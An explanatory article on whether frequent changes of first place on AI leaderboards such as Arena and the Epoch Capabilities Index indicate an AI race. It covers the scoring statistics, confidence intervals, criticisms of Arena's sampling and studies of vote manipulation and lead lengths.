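# Turnover at the top of public AI model leaderboards as a measure of the AI race

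## Public AI leaderboards and the idea of reading a race from them

A public AI leaderboard is a web page that ranks AI models by score and adds new models as companies release them. Most entries are large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that build them, known in the field as labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. The model in first place changes often, and many people treat the frequency of those changes as a measure of how hard the labs are competing. This interpretation is natural and may be partly right, but it involves several separate claims, and how far the number of changes supports them depends on what each leaderboard measures.

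### The three main leaderboards

Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees two replies side by side without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one; Arena turns the votes into ratings. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, was called Chatbot Arena until 2024 and then LMArena, and became a company in April 2025 under Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica. On 22 November 2026, the main text board of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 points. The board's heading describes a ranking for "everyday chat", which is narrower than overall ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all cite their Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The press also treats the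 board as a scoreboard for the industry. Sherwood News' *AI leaderboard maker LMArena hits $1.7 billion valuation* recommended it to anyone wanting to know "who's up and who's down".

Some companies on the leaderboard are also Arena's customers. Since September 2025, Arena has sold labs and other businesses detailed analyses of how their models perform, and by June 2026 those sales were running at $100 million a year. Labs also test models on Arena before release, which affects how a first place should be interpreted. LMArena (2025) counted more than 300 such tests by April 2025.

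Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, tests the models itself instead of asking the public. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of results on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one test, the model works through business projects with thousands of source files, and a panel of other AI models grades the documents it produces. In another, it makes code changes to open-source software. The index covers mainly English text, and the company admits that it has limits but still calls it a "more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric". The company revises the tests regularly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released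 version 4.1.1 on 6 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was first with 63 points. Commentators use the scores as shorthand for how good a model is. In the same month, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) called a small Chinese model, Qwen 3.8 27B, "truly astonishing" because its score of 52 equalled that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, covers a longer period. A single benchmark stops separating the best models once they all score close to 100% on it, so a test that distinguished the models of 2023 is useless for those of 2026. Epoch AI therefore pools results from many benchmarks, nearly 40 at the index's launch, and uses the overlaps to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Each model gets one number on an arbitrary scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI likens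 the index to an IQ test and warns that a lab can tune a model to particular benchmarks, which gives it a score that overstates its capability. Because the scale spans years, writers tend to use ECI for claims about how long leads last. The website Globaia plots it under the heading "The Race No One Agreed To Run" and counts 12 occasions on which the record passed from one lab to another.

ECI and Arena measure different things and produce different winners, so a claim that the lead changed hands is incomplete without the name of the leaderboard. In one Epoch AI list, an OpenAI model from 3 September 2026 ranked first on ECI with a score of 166, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had models in the top ten. On Arena that November, Google held the first three places and OpenAI had no model in the top fifteen. The snapshots are from different dates, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is wide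 enough to show that the two leaderboards rank companies differently.

### Leader, turnover, lead length and race intensity

The leader is the model with the highest published score on a given leaderboard on a given date. Turnover is the number of times the leader changes per unit of time. Lead length is the number of days from taking first place to losing it. Leads are shorter on average when turnover is higher, because more changes in a year leave less time for each leader.

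Both are counts of models, so they include self-successions, in which a company's new model replaces its own older one. Google holds the first three places on Arena, for example, and a new Google model could take over from Gemini 4 Carbon without anybody outside Google having done anything. A self-succession raises turnover as much as a rival's success would.

Race intensity, unlike turnover, is how strongly companies change their spending, release dates or safety work because of what rivals do. A lab that spends heavily is not racing in this sense if it would have spent the same without competitors. Leaderboards list scores and sometimes release dates, but not budgets, abandoned launch plans or time spent on safety tests. Anyone who infers race intensity from turnover therefore has to argue for the connection.

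### Claude 3 Opus passes GPT-4

An episode from March 2024 shows why people find the argument appealing. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released a year earlier, had held first place on Arena for so long that people called any model with similar scores "GPT-4-class", according to Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*. On 26 March, an update with more than 70,000 new votes put Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in first place.

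Claude 3 Opus had 1,253 points and the two best versions of GPT-4 had 1,251 and 1,248. The table ranked all three first because the votes did not show a clear difference between them. The next model, Google's Gemini Pro, was well behind at 1,203. A careful headline would have said that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI.

Most commentary went further and treated the change as part of a race. Tom's Guide described Claude as "finally knocking" GPT-4 into second place, and added that Anthropic "may not hold the position for long", since OpenAI was expected to release GPT-5 that year. The technology news site The Decoder wrote on 27 March that OpenAI's lead was "slipping" and that the company would probably counter soon, perhaps with GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 in the summer. Willison (2024), in *The king is dead*, instead saw the event as good news about choice in a market. He found it "reassuring" that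 the best available models came from a vendor other than OpenAI, and pointed out that it had taken everyone else a year to catch up.

OpenAI regained the lead within about two and a half weeks. The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus* (2024) reports that a new version of GPT-4 took first place on 12 April, although Claude 3 Opus stayed ahead on longer requests. Such a quick exchange of the lead looks much like a race.

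The sequence of releases gives no evidence about motive. OpenAI may have hurried the April version out because of Claude, or it may have set the date back in the winter, and the ranking would look the same either way. The Decoder had predicted a counter-attack with a new generation of model in the summer, but OpenAI released an update to its old model in the spring. That update could equally have been a hasty response or routine maintenance.

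### The steps from turnover to a race

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that GPT-4 had led ECI for roughly a year and that no model since had led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* compared that year with a median of about seven weeks for later leaders and concluded that competition had become "much fiercer". The article also offered a more cautious interpretation, that GPT-4 was an outlier at launch and its rivals needed a long time to match it. On that view, GPT-4's long lead was unusual, and the shorter leads since may be normal.

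People who worry about AI safety have reason to carry the thought further. Spelled out, the whole argument runs:

1. The leader changes often.
2. So the leading labs must be close to one another in ability.
3. So each lab is under pressure to release quickly, because a delay of a few weeks can cost it first place.
4. So less time may go to safety testing, the checks before release on whether a model could, say, help someone build a weapon or act against its operators' instructions.

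The Decoder's article discusses only competition. The claims about release pressure and safety testing go beyond the article and need separate support.

The lead can change often even when the rivals are not close, because two labs could take turns overtaking each other by large margins. In practice the jumps have been small. The Decoder noted that they are smaller than in the GPT-4 era, so in this case frequent changes are reasonable, though not conclusive, evidence that the labs are close.

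The inference from closeness at the top of a leaderboard to pressure on labs is weaker, because it assumes that labs value first place. Some evidence suggests they do. Labs quote their rankings at launch, and The Next Web (2026) reported in January that developers and labs also refer to Arena's rankings before releases and product decisions. But quoting a good ranking takes little effort, whereas moving a launch date disrupts the work of hundreds of people, so a lab that quotes its ranking may not be willing to move a launch date for it.

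The worry is that a lab in a hurry will cut its safety tests short, but it could instead hire more testers and run checks in parallel, drop a feature, or release a modest update while the larger model waits. The last step of the argument is therefore only a possibility, and no amount of leaderboard data can show that it happens.

### What turnover could reflect

Turnover on a leaderboard could double for at least three reasons: the labs have become closer in performance, they are all improving faster, or they have started to react more strongly to one another. Only the third is a race in the strict sense.

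The top models' scores can be very close. In Epoch AI's table for its study of leads, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.29 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.00. The confidence interval, the range within which a model's true score probably lies, ran from about 158 to 170 for the first and from about 158 to 169 for the second. With ranges that wide, a difference of 0.29 is too small to show which model is better. The order was reversed in the later list with the September model at its head. There, Anthropic's model of 9 June, the release date of Claude Fable 5, had 163 points, and the better of OpenAI's two models of 23 April, the release date of GPT-5.5 Pro, had 162. Epoch AI fits all its data together, so new results for some models can slightly change the scores of others and, when the scores are this close, change which model leads.

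When scores rise faster, a lead of the same number of points lasts less time. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For models without that training, the figure was 6 points a year. A rival three points behind the leader would need six months to reach the leader's present score at the slower rate, and about eleven weeks at the faster one. The lead can therefore shrink to less than half its length without any change in the labs' attitudes to each other. On Arena, Claude 3 Opus was first in March 2024 and in 268th place by November 2026, which gives a sense of how far the whole field has moved.

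Faster progress is hard to rule out as an explanation for the shorter leads, because the two began within about two months of each other. GPT-4 lost its lead on ECI in February 2024, and Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024. A chart that shows only the leads getting shorter is therefore not enough to show whether rivalry increased or progress sped up.

Progress may well have sped up because the labs were racing, with each spending more because the others did. Evidence for this has to come from the labs' budgets and decisions, because turnover is at best a late sign of racing and can also have other causes.

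A lab reacts to a rival if it brings a launch forward after hearing of the rival's, raises its budget to match, or drops a week of tests to release first. Turnover can be high even when labs aren't reacting to each other or racing. For example, two labs that have never heard of each other could each release a model every four months on a schedule fixed long ago. If the schedules are two months apart and every new model beats the current leader, first place changes six times a year.

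A race can also be intense when turnover is zero, which is more troubling for anyone reassured by a stable leaderboard. A lab that sees a rival gaining may double its spending, cut its tests short and stay in front. GPT-4's long stay at the top is similarly ambiguous. The leader on ECI hardly changed for a year, but the ranking does not show whether the other labs were working as hard as they could to catch up.

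## How Arena turns votes into a first place

The top scores are now so close that details of how Arena turns votes into scores, such as how it treats long answers, can change which model comes first.

### From a prompt to a vote

A visitor reads the two anonymous answers to a prompt and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site then shows which models wrote them. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, and votes from the mode in which users choose the models never count. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents the method as a way to measure how well models suit human preferences, which have no answer key.

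Arena pairs models only partly at random. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's testing policy, requires every battle (Arena's term for a comparison) to include at least one publicly available model. New and leading models appear more often. A model joins the leaderboard once its score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

Arena discards some votes before it calculates the rankings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter from July 2025 that removes around 10% of votes because they come from heavily repeated prompts. Another filter removes just under 4% because the visitor tried to make a model reveal its name. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded users whose voting looks arbitrary.

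In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats as well. It had been turning 10% of one-model conversations into battles, which had longer and harder prompts and more coding. Votes in these battles were also biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them from the scores.

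### From votes to a score

The simplest score would be the share of battles a model wins, but that would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking players from the results of individual matches. It gives every model one number for its strength, and the difference between two numbers sets the odds. If model A's score is d points above model B's, the probability that A wins a vote against B is:

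P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%. A lead of 4 points means winning 1/(1 + 10^(−4/400)), or about 50.6%, of votes that aren't ties. Telling such a small edge from luck at the usual 95% level would take about 29,000 votes between those two models alone.

The models' true strengths are unknown, so a computer estimates them by finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It does this by maximizing the sum, over all votes, of the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the actual winner. A tie counts as half a win for each side. The scores are calculated together, so they depend on one another. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the fit places A above C even if A and C have never been compared, and a new vote between B and C can shift A's score slightly.

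The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the level of the scale is arbitrary. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analysed a version in which Arena fixed one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and measured the others from there. By February 2026 Mixtral had 1,198 points, according to Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026), an automated copy of the board. Claude 3 Opus, which took first place with 1,253 points in March 2024, had 1,322 on the same copy, although the model had not changed. Comparing a leader's score from 2024 with another's from 2026 therefore means little unless both scores come from the same calculation.

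Arena's early rankings used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game, so the result depends on the order of the games. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced the change to Bradley–Terry in its December 2023 post *Chatbot Arena* and reported "significantly more stable ratings". Bradley–Terry fits ratings to all the votes at once. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (2024) that as votes accumulate, these ratings settle on the true strengths, if fixed true strengths exist, while Elo ratings keep moving.

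### A two-point lead in September 2026

Every score comes with a 95% confidence interval, which narrows as more votes come in. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 ± 9 points from 4,427 votes in February 2026 and 1,498 ± 3 from 76,015 votes in September. The interval accounts for chance in which votes were cast, but not for cheating or a change in the kinds of people voting.

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology news site, lists the top models on the text leaderboard for 31 August to 6 September. "High" and "max" are settings that control how long a model reasons before answering. The last column shows each model's best rank consistent with the intervals, calculated from the rounded figures.

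| Model | Company | Score | Votes | Best possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 5 | 27,189 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | Anthropic | 1,505 ± 4 | 72,099 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Anthropic | 1,504 ± 11 | 2,906 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | Anthropic | 1,502 ± 4 | 60,103 | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 1,499 ± 10 | 3,240 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1,498 ± 3 | 76,015 | 2 |
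| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1,494 ± 4 | 61,238 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | Google | 1,494 ± 9 | 5,125 | 1 |

Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.6 (high) by 2 points. Their 95% intervals extend 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the standard errors are about 2.55 and 2.04 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.55² + 2.04²), or about 3.27 points. The lead is therefore 0.61 standard errors, which corresponds to a probability of about 73% that Fable 5 is truly ahead.

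The 73% is approximate. Both scores come from the same fit, so their errors are not fully independent. The published scores are also rounded, so a displayed gap of 2 points could be anything from 1 to 3, which would put the probability between about 62% and 82%.

Fable 5.1 was more likely than Opus 4.6 to be better than the leader, Fable 5, with a chance of about 31% against 27%. It scored one point lower than Opus 4.6, but it had so few votes that its true score could easily have been much higher. Again assuming independent errors, the probability that Fable 5 was truly the best of all the listed models is only about one half. Anthropic made Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.6, so a change of leader among them would be a self-succession.

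### Ranks and ties

Until November 2025, Arena's ranks accounted for this uncertainty. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could tie for first.

Four models shared first place in October 2025, as LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* shows. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,451 points, two Claude models had 1,446 and 1,445, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February, had 1,441. ChatGPT-4o had 1,440 points but ranked second. The two OpenAI models' vote counts explain this better than the one-point difference in score. ChatGPT-4o had 40,052 votes, enough to show that one model was clearly better than it. GPT-4.5 shared first place partly because it had only 14,644 votes and therefore a wider confidence interval.

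Arena changed the rule that November. Each model now has a unique rank, which simply follows the order of the scores, and a "rank spread" from its best to its worst plausible position:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above the model's own.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limits are above the model's lower limit.

In the February 2026 copy of the board, GPT-4.5 ranked 19th (with a spread from 11 to 27) and ChatGPT-4o ranked 20th (with a spread from 15 to 25), with only 2 points between them. The old rule would have ranked them 11th and 15th, four places apart instead of one.

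In the September table, the lower limit of Fable 5's interval was 1,502, and five other listed models had upper limits above that, so its rank spread ran from 1 to at least 6. Under the old rule, six models from three companies would have shared first place. Gemini 3.8 Flash would have been one of them, but Claude Opus 4.7, with the same score of 1,494, would not, because it had twelve times as many votes and so a narrower interval.

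Requiring that two models' intervals not overlap is a cautious test of whether their scores differ. The intervals for Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 (high) overlap unless the gap exceeds 9 points, whereas a direct 95% test of the difference requires a gap of only about 6.4. Arena defines two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which allows even more ties. By that definition, Fable 5 tied with the ordinary setting of Opus 4.6, although their intervals do not overlap.

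The highest-scoring model is the same under both rules, but someone counting the models ranked 1 would find several at a time before November 2025 and exactly one afterwards. Showing a single first place makes the board easier to read, but it also makes a small lead easier to mistake for a real one.

Close finishes may also be getting more common. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found that the top of the field in Arena data was increasingly crowded. In their mathematical model, crowding can arise when developers who are already ahead find it harder to improve further, which lets others catch up. The data partly fit this, because developers improved most in the categories where they lagged.

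### Style control

A long answer with headings and lists can win votes because of how it looks. Style control adds a term to the Bradley–Terry fit to estimate how much length and formatting affect votes, and removes that effect from the scores. In the formula, d becomes d + s, where s is the advantage from the difference in style. Suppose one model wins 52.9% of its votes against another, which would normally mean a 20-point lead. If its longer answers alone are estimated to be worth 20 points, the two models get equal scores.

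Style control was already the default for text by 26 August 2025, when Arena made an exception for its separate board for models that search the web. The switch for text probably came before July 2025, because Arena has logged all its method changes since then and this one isn't in the log.

The search board shows how much the correction can change the ranking. In the October 2025 snapshot, each search model has two unlabeled ranks based on the same votes. Search used the ordinary fit by default, so the second rank is most likely the one with style control. Grok 4 Fast was alone in first place in the ordinary ranking and shared third in the other. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 went from shared second to shared first, and Grok 4 fell from second to eighth.

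Neither ranking is simply correct. A longer answer may win because it looks thorough or because it contains more of what the reader needed, and the fit cannot fully separate the two. Arena left style control off for search because style affected votes differently there, and it wanted to study the effect first. Switching the default complicates a count of turnover because it revises the ranking and can produce a new leader on a day when no lab has released anything.

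### Unequal sampling, data and removals

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive criticism of how Arena collects its votes. It combines records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of its authors worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on Arena. Besides private testing, it criticizes how often Arena shows different models, who receives the resulting data and which models Arena retires.

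To measure how often models appear, they collected about 5,800 random battles from January to March 2025. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles. The highest daily share was 22% for xAI, the maker of Grok, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for the small company Reka. These maximums probably overstate the gap somewhat, because the sample averages only about 65 battles a day, and the highest daily share in such a small sample is partly due to chance.

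LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirmed that the company shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give users a better experience. The largest labs often have several of the best models. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to the kinds of battle that occur most often, which, according to its policy, keeps the scores unbiased however often a model appears. That answers much of the criticism of the scoring, but reweighting also widens the confidence intervals and so produces more ties.

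In every battle, Arena sends a real user's prompt to the companies whose models answer it, and a developer that serves its own models receives all of their prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. Another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

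Arena objected that the share for open models was 40.9%, and that the critics had left out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. The dispute is mostly about categories, since the critics' own two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Both counts still show a concentration in two companies.

Arena data are useful for training because prompts recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. They trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts with an AI model as judge, the three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so training on Arena data improved the model's results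 on Arena-style prompts but not its general knowledge.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes and that the result does not carry over to the live board. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% equals about 200 points, many times the gap between the leading models. The advantage at the top must be far smaller, because the leading labs all receive Arena data and the experiment started from a model that had seen none. But a lab would need only a few points to overtake a close rival for first place, and the experiment makes an advantage of that size plausible.

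Arena is accused of having stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, while its official list of retired models had 47 names. The removals affected 87.8% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary models. Bradley–Terry scoring relies on all models facing the same kind of task. If prompts shift towards coding after a model has been removed, its old results no longer show how it would perform, but they still affect the scores of the models it was compared with.

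Singh and colleagues tested this with a simulation of four invented models and two types of task. The first 1,000 battles were mostly of one type, and the mix then shifted to the other for 1,000 more. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order of the four. The example is extreme, with win rates swinging from 90% to 20% between tasks. On the real board, the damage to first place is probably limited, because the current leaders are compared with one another under current conditions. Older models' scores are less reliable, as are comparisons between leaders from different years. Arena promised in its reply to mark retired models clearly, and its 2026 policy provides for a public list of them.

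### How few votes can change the leader

A change of leader can also depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would put a different model first. Trying every combination is impossible with tens of thousands of votes, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential ones and reran the full calculation to check the result.

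Deleting two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes moved first place from the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to the November 2023 version. In both deleted votes, the November version had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Unexpected results like these affect scores more than expected ones. When the formula gives a model a 91% chance of winning, a loss affects its score about ten times as much as a win.

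Other rankings were much harder to overturn. Overturning the MT-bench ranking, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and more careful judges explain the difference. But a ranking will also be hard to overturn if the best model is well ahead, whatever the quality of the votes.

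*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the test to reversed and added votes. On the same Arena data, reversing three votes or adding nine changed the leader. Its method needed five deletions where Huang and colleagues had needed two, so these searches do not necessarily find the smallest set of votes. A stricter test counted a change only if the new leader's interval lay wholly above the old leader's. Across the paper's data sets, that took about 13 times as many altered votes on average.

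Both studies examine the worst case, in which somebody picks exactly the votes that matter. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that changing the same number of votes at random barely affected the overall order. The data set was also small compared with the 9.2 million votes Arena had by November 2026.

Later, in February 2026, the two GPT-4 versions each had more than 90,000 votes and exactly 1,313 points. This suggests that two votes could reverse their order because the models were almost equal. The result casts little doubt on a lead of 20 or 30 points, but when two models are nearly level, a change of leader may reflect a few odd votes rather than any difference between the models.

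### Vote rigging

The same closeness makes cheating easier. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), whose authors worked with Arena's developers, estimated from simulations that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could raise or lower a model's position if the site had no defences. A cheat would need far more conversations than that, because they would have to wait for the chosen model to appear.

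Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, added simulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones and found that hundreds of added votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. Their method needed fewer votes because Arena fits all the scores together, so votes between other models also affect the target's score. In their main demonstration, a model rose 15 places, but it started far down the board, where many models have similar scores.

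Both teams ran their experiments offline, so their figures show what an attack would need if it got past the site's checks. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast one person could vote and tests for suspicious users. It was adding logins and further bot checks in response to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. The paper includes a note from Arena saying that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the board. This is limited reassurance, because a successful attempt would be one that Arena had not noticed. Min and colleagues tested several defences of their own and concluded that the site needed stronger ones.

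## Measuring how long a lead lasts: the Epoch Capabilities Index

ECI is meant for comparing scores from different years, which is hard to do with Arena's scores. In July 2026 Epoch AI used it to measure how long each leading model since GPT-4 had stayed in first place. The results depend on several counting rules, and a difference of a fraction of a point can change whether a model counts as a leader.

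### How ECI combines benchmarks

ECI connects models from different years through intermediate models that were tested on both older and newer benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes this as stitching benchmarks together. It mentions 41 benchmarks, and by July 2026 there were more than 50.

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C (its ECI score) and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then:

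expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This curve has the same shape as Arena's formula for votes, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its difficulty, but only over a narrow range. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

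The formula can also estimate a model's capability from its score. A score of 80% on ARC-AGI alone would suggest a capability of about 152, while 80% on WeirdML would suggest about 163. A real model's results often conflict like this, so a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to find values that fit all the scores. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less weight. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near either end provide little information about its capability.

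When ECI launched, Epoch AI found that a 5-point gap corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete about half the time.

Some of the underlying scores come from the labs' own launch documents, and a lab can publish only its good results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It leaves out Elo-style ratings because the formula only works with scores between 0 and 1. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and some of its safety researchers worked on. ECI ranks Google DeepMind's models, but Epoch AI owns the index independently.

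### The study of leads

For its study, Epoch AI used scores for 168 models released since January 2023 and picked out those that beat every earlier model on release. A model's lead runs from its own release to the release of the next model that beats it. These were the six longest:

| Model | Company | Took first place | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
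| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

Epoch AI counted 17 leaders after GPT-4, with a median lead of about seven weeks. GPT-4's lead was 3.6 times as long as the next longest.

The study has four stated limits. ECI has no public scores for models from before 2023, so an earlier model may have led for longer, although provisional estimates make that unlikely. Any increase in the top score, however small, counts as a change of leader. Scores can shift when Epoch AI adds data and recalculates them. GPT-5.5 Pro was still in the lead when the study ended.

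The study also had to reconstruct most of the leads in the table, because ECI launched only in late 2025. So OpenAI and Anthropic could not have responded to an ECI ranking in 2024.

### How large a gap should count

Most changes of leader on ECI are small. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, based on data from 1 September 2026, contains 17 changes of leader from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In 14 of them, the new leader beat the previous one by less than 3 points, and in four of those by less than 1.

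Claude 3 Opus ended even GPT-4's long lead by only 0.32 points, a small margin given that the 90% interval for GPT-4's score ran from about 121 to 130. If Claude 3 Opus had scored slightly lower, GPT-4 would have led for 392 days, until an updated GPT-4 Turbo replaced it. An earlier GPT-4 Turbo, which the list dates to January 2024, fell 0.21 points short of GPT-4. If it had scored slightly higher, GPT-4's lead would have lasted 317 days. Even 317 days is more than three times as long as any lead since, so the study's main result does not depend on these small gaps.

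A strict rule would count a change only when the new model's whole interval lies above the old leader's. Applied to the September list, this leaves six changes instead of 17:

- GPT-4 leads for 548 days, until o1-mini.
- The next five leads last between 96 and 120 days, with a median of 107.
- GPT-5.4 Pro takes first place in March 2026, and no later model on the list displaces it.

Anthropic never leads under this rule. Epoch AI expected a test of statistical significance to lengthen several leads "moderately", but the median lead more than doubles. As on Arena, requiring that intervals not overlap is probably too strict.

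*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of ECI that estimates the probability that one model is better than another. In November 2026, Epoch AI used it to estimate a 72% chance that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it was more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. In the scores published the month before, Astra was level with Opus 5.5 and 3 points ahead of Fable 5.1. A gap of 3 points between top models therefore seems to be fairly good evidence of a real difference.

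Requiring a 3-point gap would leave eight changes of leader between GPT-4 and Fable 5. But with any fixed threshold, small score differences can still decide which models count as leaders. Under this one, GPT-5 would miss first place by 0.06 points, and GPT-5 Pro, released two months later with a score only 0.29 points higher, would take it instead.

### Which dates to use

A model can have several plausible release dates. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and a preview version on 31 March. The study evidently used the earlier date, which gives o1 its 98-day lead. The September list uses the later one, which would make that lead 104 days. Epoch AI's statement that no model since GPT-4 has led for 100 days or more therefore depends on which Gemini release is counted.

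Using announcement dates can change the ranking much more. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it on 16 April 2025. The table behind the study lists the December date as o3's publication date and 5 December as o1's. If leads were counted from publication dates, o1 would have led for 15 days and o3 for 172, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would never have led. Release dates are better for most purposes, because outsiders can test a model only once they have access to it. But announcement dates may be better for studying how labs react to each other, since that is when rivals learn of a model.

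Counting leaders also requires a rule for models released on the same day. The September list has 16 leaders from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, one fewer than the study counted. The missing one may be Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. In the study's table, both models scored higher than the previous leader, and GPT-5.3 Codex scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6. Depending on the rule, Opus 4.6 either counts as a leader for zero days or doesn't count as a leader.

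Models that few people can use may be missing from the ECI data. Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview when the company announced it in April 2026, but it is not in the September data. ECI therefore measures leads among the models that Epoch AI can score, and a lab may have a better model that it hasn't released.

### Averages and unfinished leads

The 15 finished leads from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.4 Pro have a median length of 49 days and a mean of 52, using the earlier date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding GPT-4 raises the median only to 52 days but the mean to 71. The median describes a typical lead better, but it barely reflects the length of GPT-4's lead, the most unusual fact in the data, so it makes sense to report GPT-4 separately, as Epoch AI does.

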